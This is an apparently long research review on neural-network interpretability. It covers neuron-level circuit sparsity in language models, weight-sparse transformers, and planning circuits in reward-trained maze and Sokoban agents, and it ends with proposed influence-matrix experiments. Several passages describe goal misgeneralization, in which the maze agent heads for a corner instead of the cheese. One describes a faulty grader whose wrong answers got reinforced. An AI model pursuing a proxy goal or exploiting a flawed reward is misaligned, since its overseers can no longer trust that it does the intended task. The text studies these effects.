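If a network's behaviour comes from one big circuit, most of its neurons should matter for most of its predictions. Researchers can check this by switching off all but a few neurons and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Several groups did so in 2026 and drew different conclusions.

The dispute was partly about whether single neurons are worth studying. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, and superposition was the leading explanation. Researchers had therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that convert a layer's activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The new work returned to studying neurons directly.

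### A hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it should prefer "does" to "do", and after "The athletes that the managers like" it should prefer "do". The researchers measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They scored each neuron much as Han and colleagues did, using the difference in its activity between the two sentences and its effect on the gap. Then they kept the top neurons, froze the others at their average activity and tested the model on new sentences. The result is a measure called faithfulness:

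faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with every neuron frozen) ÷ (gap in the full model − gap with every neuron frozen)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron frozen and 3.6 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but freezes the circuit and leaves the other neurons active. It should be close to 0, since the behaviour should disappear without the circuit.

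About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the numbers an MLP layer writes to the residual stream instead of the activity of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from those output numbers were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the layer applies its nonlinear rule to each neuron separately, which encourages training to line functions up with neurons but not with the output numbers.

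The figure of 100 understates how much of the model the prediction uses. As in Han and colleagues' study, the scores miss neurons that do the same work in the singular and plural cases. Such a neuron can still help later layers predict a verb when it is frozen at its average value. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits when they scored neurons on single sentences, but they still tested those circuits by freezing the other neurons at their average values and comparing two verbs. The count also leaves out attention heads. The figure is better read as the number of MLP neurons that carry the distinction between singular and plural.

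A second experiment used a harder task. A related model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which meant getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each contributed noticeably to the answer. They picked 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

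This is good evidence that some neurons have specific roles, but weaker evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes the much broader claim that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

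Cammarata helped find some of that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which describes a car feature in InceptionV1 that seems to spread into neurons for dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the network uses the same parts to recognise cars and dogs.

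Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's architecture for how hard its late layers are to understand. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

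This result only partly undermines Millidge's main evidence for one big circuit, which was InceptionV1. Later features can still depend on earlier ones even if every neuron is readable. However, Cammarata's account suggests that concepts sharing a neuron tend to be related. If so, damage to a neuron should mostly affect related concepts.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The newer figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and including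 weak responses makes neurons look less specialised. Cammarata also describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had unrelated jobs.

Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron multiplies its activity by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, one neuron contributes "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning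 across most of the network.

A neuron can be this easy to interpret and still affect otherwise unrelated behaviours. Weakening the "John" neuron, for example, could affect answers about both software and the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent concepts related to the fact. Because each of these neurons can serve other facts too, removing one fact without affecting others is much harder, even when the neurons are easy to interpret.

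### Counting neurons on ordinary text

Predicting a verb or a state capital is a narrow test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router picks experts with 4,096 neurons in total for each token in each layer. Keeping the 320 most strongly active of these neurons and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

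Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile of its activity or below the 3rd. Researchers could also describe these values best. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether a passage was one the neuron would respond to or random text. The second model was right 95% of the time. When a neuron was removed, activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some have unrelated roles.

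A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a few predictions. Suppose the average loss is 2, so that a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the rise is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. If it all comes from one token in 100, the loss on that token rises by 5.8, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 330. A model could then predict ordinary prose well but make mistakes on the few tokens that are critical to an argument.

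The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents the results came from and proposed harder ones, including gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An average over familiar text does not show how many neurons a model needs for these.

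*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave the most detailed challenge two weeks later. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no separate experts, so every token passes through all the neurons.

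In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
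| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed for one prediction falls by almost half from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises about twentyfold. Tracing a prediction neuron by neuron is therefore far more work in the larger model.

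For the one-big-circuit hypothesis, the share of neurons a prediction uses is more informative than the number. If two unrelated predictions each used a random set of neurons, the sets would have about 5,300 neurons in common in the smallest Gemma 3 model, or 37.9% of each set. In the largest, they would have about 61,000 in common, but this is only 21.5% of each set, so changing one prediction's neurons would affect a smaller part of what the other depends on. Real predictions do not use random sets, so the actual overlap could be much higher or lower. Even so, shares of 20% to 40% are hard to reconcile with a network in which nearly every neuron matters for each prediction, at least if a 2.9% rise in loss is small enough to ignore.

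The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert that each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has in addition to the experts the router chooses. The shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting its neurons as kept raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed about 12%.

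Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them, but looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens by similarity, without the router. Much of the apparent specialisation in those two models therefore came from how the router sorted the tokens. The group had not yet checked the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

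### Few neurons, many connections

Even if a prediction needs few neurons, those neurons may be tightly connected. A short note from OpenAI's weight-sparsity project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from circuit sparsity, where most features do not connect to most others. The counts by Tigges and colleagues and inneratom-ai concern activity, and a network can have sparse activity even if every active neuron influences every later one.

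Arora and colleagues' results hint at this. They took the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement and removed the weakest of up to 500,000 possible connections between them. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The neurons are a small part of the whole model, but they form a dense circuit, with an average of at least 100 outgoing connections per neuron.

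Gao and colleagues built weight-sparse transformers, in which training directly reduces the number of connections. The task circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's, and the smallest are simple enough to follow completely. One model uses a circuit of only 12 nodes (neurons or channels) to close a string in Python code with the right quotation mark. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second to the end of the string.

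More complex tasks gave less tidy circuits. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. The six main channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues often found concepts spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

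Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. Because the model averages the signal, a very long list should dilute it and make a nested list look flat. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that an ordinary model may use much the same method, but spread over many more parts. In another experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate activity between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The ordinary model therefore has an adjustable counterpart to at least one simple signal in the sparse model, although the experiment does not show that adjusting it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

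Both lines of evidence come from small models and simple tasks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the largest models. It is therefore unclear whether circuits with few connections could also produce complex behaviours.

It is also unclear how far the extracted circuits reflect what the models do. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models for two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit needed only about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Ordinary text gives a model no reason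 to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning probably created the behaviour by what it deleted.

Another test used sentences about two people, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. The researcher pruned the model on sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so they used a rule that the full model does not rely on. The researcher set deleted nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues had used average values instead, which may give more faithful but larger circuits.

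A commenter on the replication suspected that recent work on neurons has a similar problem, because the effects of the deleted parts can cancel out. The commenter recommended deleting random or deliberately harmful combinations of parts, as parameter decomposition does. The objection applies more to circuits chosen for their effect on a particular answer, like those of Arora and colleagues, than to counts made by keeping the most active neurons. That method involves no search for a convenient set, but it doesn't test the harmful combinations either.

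### Readable, sparse and modular

A readable neuron has a role that people can describe. A sparse network uses few neurons or connections for each prediction. Neither readable neurons nor sparsity makes a network modular.

Suppose a network has 100 neurons and performs ten tasks, with ten neurons active in each. Each prediction uses 10% of the network, whether the tasks have separate neurons or all share the same ten. If the neurons are separate, removing one task's set harms only that task. If they are shared, removing them harms all ten tasks, and the remaining 90 neurons are irrelevant. The shared neurons might also have readable roles, such as detecting the start of a sentence or a plural noun, so distinguishing the two networks requires comparing which neurons are active across tasks.

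Parts of real models resemble each of these extremes. The shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processes every token, so the most favourable count left intact the neurons that all tasks have in common. But the circuits that Li and Subramani built from neurons overlapped very little between tasks, and Han and colleagues could disrupt one kind of reasoning with only small losses in the others. A model's predictions therefore do not all depend on the same few neurons, though some neurons probably contribute to nearly every prediction.

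The same caution applies to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an engineer who understood what it did for one behaviour would still need to check its role in other behaviours before changing it.

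## What is inside networks trained by reward alone

Most of the networks in these studies learned from text or images. In 2022, Millidge knew of almost no work on the internals of policies trained by reward, but researchers have since examined the internals of several small agents that started from random weights and learned mazes or games from reward alone.

### The maze and the cheese

The agent most closely tied to shard theory navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes a small image of the maze as input, and received a reward of 10 each time it reached the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner worked about as well as looking for cheese.

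*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, tested the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted its choice from three distances with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. If its only goal were to collect the cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, as shard theory would predict. They then looked inside the network for the source of this behaviour.

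The network is convolutional, so each layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position in the image. A layer's activity is therefore a stack of maps, called channels, each showing where some pattern occurs. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's position and whose activity moved with it.

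They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a replacement from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Such replacements changed the agent's preferred move at the decision point in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's position. The researchers also measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves across 30 mazes. For these 11 channels, it was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place, a smaller difference than they expected. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so the cheese's position made almost no difference.

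### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner, and they could not steer the agent to some places.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each step along the direct route to a target. This probability averaged 0.647 in mazes of 13 by 13 squares when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The chance of making every step correctly on a ten-step route would then be 1.3% and 2.6% respectively, although an agent can stray and still reach the target. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers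 had not found.

They also weakened the pursuit of cheese without choosing particular channels. They recorded the whole layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it while the agent moved made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it usually went on towards the corner. They obtained a second vector by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze, and adding it drew the agent more strongly to the corner. Turner reports that the two edits can be combined, with each largely keeping its effect.

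Subtracting the cheese vector removed much of the agent's cheese-seeking and left its corner-seeking in place, which is evidence that the two influences are separable. But subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent any less likely to go to the corner. A double dissociation would also require removing corner-seeking while leaving cheese-seeking in place, and no one has shown that.

### A motive or a perception?

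Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several context-dependent goals, and its representations of those goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". In the online discussion of the project, a team member went further and said that they had looked for shards and thought they had found them. The team member cited the different effects of editing different cheese channels as evidence of smaller parts.

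One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motive when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Several of the study's results favour this interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not increase cheese-seeking, although it might have been expected to if the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese. The channels look more like a map of where the cheese is, which the rest of the network uses to choose a direction.

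The maze agent therefore best fits a mixture of the two views. Its signal for the cheese is partly separable, is spread over many channels, and feeds into later layers that nobody has separated into parts. Those layers might contain one navigation mechanism that can steer towards either the cheese or the corner, or two mechanisms, one for each destination.

Another reader doubted that a network trained with a better learning algorithm would still have competing goals. The reader offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy, would reach the cheese in over 90% of new mazes. A member of the team replied that this result would be somewhat surprising, and that the original network was capable enough for the task, because one with a quarter as many channels also learned to reach the cheese every time in training. According to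 the team, even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block, which covers the whole of many mazes, sometimes went to the corner. Neither side had run the experiment with DreamerV3 at that point.

Later work supports the general point that the training method matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of choosing training levels in simple grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal in new levels. Agents trained on levels chosen for high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one, were more likely to pursue the right goal. This result concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether an agent that reliably goes to the cheese has no corner-seeking circuit or has one that the cheese signal always overrides.

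### What an earlier reward leaves behind

Shard theory also predicts that a network's motives depend on the history of its rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this in 108 maze agents. Each learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most were then trained to reach a different one. After training, the researchers placed the agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

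The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage usually persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agent formed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses would value crosses less than if its first goal had not been red.

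A simple explanation is that policy gradients strengthen moves that turn out better than expected. An agent that already heads for red things earns the reward from the start of the second stage, so few of its moves beat expectations and training does little to strengthen a response to crosses. In Saxe and colleagues' work, shared pathways held back dedicated ones in much the same way.

These results show that one reward can affect what an agent learns from the next, and the effect depends on what the two situations have in common. Like emergent misalignment, this is consistent with both shard theory and a single coupled network. Brown and Young did not edit the agents' circuits to find out which explanation is correct.

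### A planner in Sokoban

Sokoban is a harder test because it requires planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The most closely studied agents use a recurrent network called DRC, which has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move. Training rewards the network for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. The network is not given the rules of the game or a method for finding a solution.

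Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent trained by reward alone to push boxes onto targets decides on a route in advance. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

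To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and the first step of the long route as planned. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

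| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random edit | Box goes the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also worked fairly often, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. The rest shows that the agent follows the plan the probes detect.

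Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits in another DRC network on difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for at least one alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. They also looked for signals representing which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill. Probes could partly predict both, but editing these signals worked in no more than about 15% of cases, even by the looser count. The choice of box and target may therefore be a by-product of the plan rather than a separate signal that directs the planner.

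### How the planner works

In a second study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. Of the 96 channels, 59 record future movements, mostly with separate channels for up, down, left and right. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel marks a planned push of a box to the right from that square.

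They then worked out from the weights how the network makes its plan. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets first mark the squares beside them. Other kernels extend each mark one square at a time along the channel's direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels pass activity to the channel for another direction, so a path usually runs straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the same extending kernels carry back along the path, erasing the dead end. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

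The researchers checked several of these steps by altering the network. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, two equally good routes both stayed active, whereas in the intact network only one did. When they made the negative values at walls positive, paths that would normally have shrunk often survived. This edit worked in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

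They also erased the values that groups of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the image. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The other 37 channels include the agent's signals for targets, which the network could immediately restore because the targets are visible in every image. The comparison therefore does not show that the agent can do without those signals.

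The evidence from Sokoban agents supports one shared planning mechanism. The same kernels plan for every box, and damage to the path channels affects the whole game. But the mechanism has parts with different functions, and researchers could alter a single comparison between directions or a single step of a route. The mechanism also contains at least some of the agent's preferences. The agent normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and no separate signal for length seems to be involved. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one.

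The evidence for a shared planner has two limits. First, a convolutional network applies the same kernels at every square, so it could hardly have learned a different planner for each part of the board. Second, all four boxes serve the same purpose, so training on Sokoban gives an agent no reason to develop separate motives. An agent rewarded for two unrelated activities might develop separate motives that both use one planner.

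This kind of training does at least produce the planner reliably. Four other networks with different random starts developed similar path channels and extending kernels. The competition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man.

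### Modules that training had to pay for

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* comes closest to finding separate circuits for separate behaviours in agents trained by reward. Its agents move around a small grid to reach a goal or a particular key, and their policy networks have just two hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle penalised connections, especially long ones, and periodically rearranged the neurons to shorten the connections. As they increased the penalty, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement.

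Disabling a module mostly stopped moves along its own axis. In one network that controlled movement in three dimensions, disabling the module for forward and backward moves reduced them by 83%. In a strongly penalised network trained to fetch keys, disabling the module for up and down moves reduced them by 95%. The division was less even with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced its moves by 91% and disabling the other reduced its moves by only 42%. In the tasks with moving obstacles, agents that lost a module succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that were fatal did not rise, so the remaining module still seemed to select suitable moves.

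These modules carry out movements, whichever goal the agent is pursuing. In the key task, both modules always used information about which key was correct. The network thus had a shared goal signal and separate parts for acting on it, the reverse of separate motives that share a planner. By the time modules appeared, the agents' scores had also fallen, by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task. As in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, the modules depended on a penalty for connections.

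### From small agents to large models

These agents are good evidence of what reward can produce, because their circuits did not come from earlier training. They show that reward can produce both a planner that serves every part of a task and a signal for one destination that researchers can alter without disabling navigation. These results refute any claim that reward always produces one kind of organisation, but they do not show which kind is more common.

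These agents differ from large models in more than size. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. It also plays on a grid, and its architecture preserves that grid, so a channel can hold a readable map of the board. Text has no such layout, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban. Each agent also learned only one kind of task. Training on thousands of tasks gives a network more opportunities to reuse the same machinery across tasks, but also more behaviours that have little in common and that separate parts might handle.

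Language models also begin reward training with abilities learned from text, whereas the maze and Sokoban agents learned theirs from reward alone. The agents' internal organisation is therefore more relevant to large policies that learn mainly from reward than to today's language models.

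## How to test which picture holds

Most of the studies above measured either how far the effects of training spread or how a finished network divides into parts. To choose between the one-big-circuit hypothesis and its rivals, researchers need to make both measurements on the same network and decide in advance which results would count against each view. The table gives each view's predictions for two behaviours, A and B, that have little in common.

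| Experiment | One big circuit | Separable circuits | Separate functions in shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, then measure B | B changes about as much as behaviours related to A | B hardly changes | B hardly changes |
| Look for directions that recur across many reward updates | No small set of directions accounts for an update | A few directions account for each update, and each lies mostly in its own neurons | A few directions account for each update, and each is spread over many neurons |
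| Remove the neurons that matter most for A | Harms A and B | Harms only A | Harms A and B |
| Remove the directions or weight pieces that matter most for A | Harms A and B | Harms only A | Harms only A |

Rewarding behaviour A and measuring the effect on behaviour B can't distinguish separable circuits from separate functions in shared neurons. That requires ablation. A large effect on B doesn't prove that the two behaviours share a circuit, because disconnected subnetworks can also produce one. Results can differ between pairs of behaviours, as they did in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, so a fair test needs many pairs. It also needs a threshold, chosen beforehand, for how small an effect must be to count the behaviours as separate.

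### An influence matrix

An influence matrix records how a reward for each behaviour affects all the others. Building one takes five steps.

1. Choose the behaviours and write two sets of prompts for each, one for training and one for testing.
2. Save the model's weights. Record the log-probability of a fixed set of answers to the test prompts.
3. Let the model answer the training prompts for behaviour i, score the answers and make one update.
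4. Measure the log-probabilities of the same fixed answers again. The average change for behaviour j goes in row i, column j.
5. Restore the saved weights and repeat with the next behaviour.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call the change in step 4 the per-step influence. Researchers could instead estimate it from the neural tangent kernel, but *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that comparing gradients is less accurate and takes more computation than measuring the change directly.

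Suppose a language model has four behaviours: adding, subtracting, apologising and thanking. The numbers below are invented. Each is the change in a behaviour's log-probability after one reward.

| Rewarded behaviour | Adding | Subtracting | Apologising | Thanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Subtracting | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Apologising | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
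| Thanking | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The matrix has two blocks, arithmetic and manners. Excluding the diagonal, where each reward acts on its own behaviour, the four entries inside the blocks average (0.20 + 0.22 + 0.18 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.20. The eight entries between the blocks average 0.12 ÷ 8 = 0.015 in absolute value. The ratio of between-block to within-block influence is 0.015 ÷ 0.20 = 0.075, which favours separable parts. If the entries between the blocks averaged 0.16 instead, the ratio would be 0.8, as the one-big-circuit hypothesis predicts.

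The average has to ignore the sign of each change, because a reward that makes apologising more likely and thanking less likely affects both, even though the two changes might cancel out. But ignoring signs also makes random noise look like influence. One remedy is to build the matrix twice from different prompts and multiply the two values for each entry. Where there is no real effect, the errors in the two values are unrelated, so their products average about zero.

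The matrix should also be roughly symmetric. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to a first approximation, training on one example changes a second as much as training on the second changes the first. In the invented matrix, rewarding addition raises subtraction by 0.20, and rewarding subtraction raises addition by 0.22. A large mismatch would suggest noise, unequal updates or steps too big for the approximation.

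### A real matrix, and its noise

In *MorphAct*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of this kind for a robot-control model with 3.4 billion weights and 65 kitchen tasks, such as closing a drawer or turning on a tap. They trained on demonstrations instead of rewards, so the matrix shows changes in prediction error. They made 260 updates, four per task, and restarted from the same weights before each one.

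Every update reduced the error on the batch it came from, by 2.38% on average, but also increased the error on 22 to 46 of the other 64 tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that tasks compete for the same weights.

The diagonal suggests another explanation, which is that an update from 16 samples mostly taught the model about those samples and hardly anything about the task. When Liu and colleagues tested each update on fresh examples of the same task, the error fell about as often as it rose (127 cases against 133). The same was true across different tasks (8,326 against 8,310). The size of the increases does hint that updates affect related situations more, since the average rise was 0.097% on fresh examples of the same task and 0.044% on other tasks. A usable matrix would need batches large enough for each reward to reliably improve its own behaviour on prompts the model did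 not train on.

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compares a robot policy's gradients on 112 tasks, then checks for noise by shuffling the task names separately in each repeat. This keeps each repeat's set of gradients intact but breaks the link between a pair of tasks in one repeat and the same pair in the next, so a pattern that survives the shuffling cannot depend on which tasks are being compared. The average cosine similarity between tasks was between −0.0002 and 0.0042, which makes strong overlap everywhere unlikely, although positive and negative similarities may have cancelled out. The gradients agreed somewhat more in the encoder, the part of the policy that processes its input, as one would expect if tasks share perception more than action.

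### Three things to hold constant

**Step size.** The clearest demonstration is in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), by a different group from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 multiplication problems, using a faulty grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some runs every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one.

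Before training, about 13% of the answers that would earn a reward were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. According to Li and colleagues, a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. To confirm this, they gave each problem its own copy of the network, so a reward on one problem could not affect another. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. Separate copies are a very good control for any influence matrix, because they show what the measurements look like when coupling is zero.

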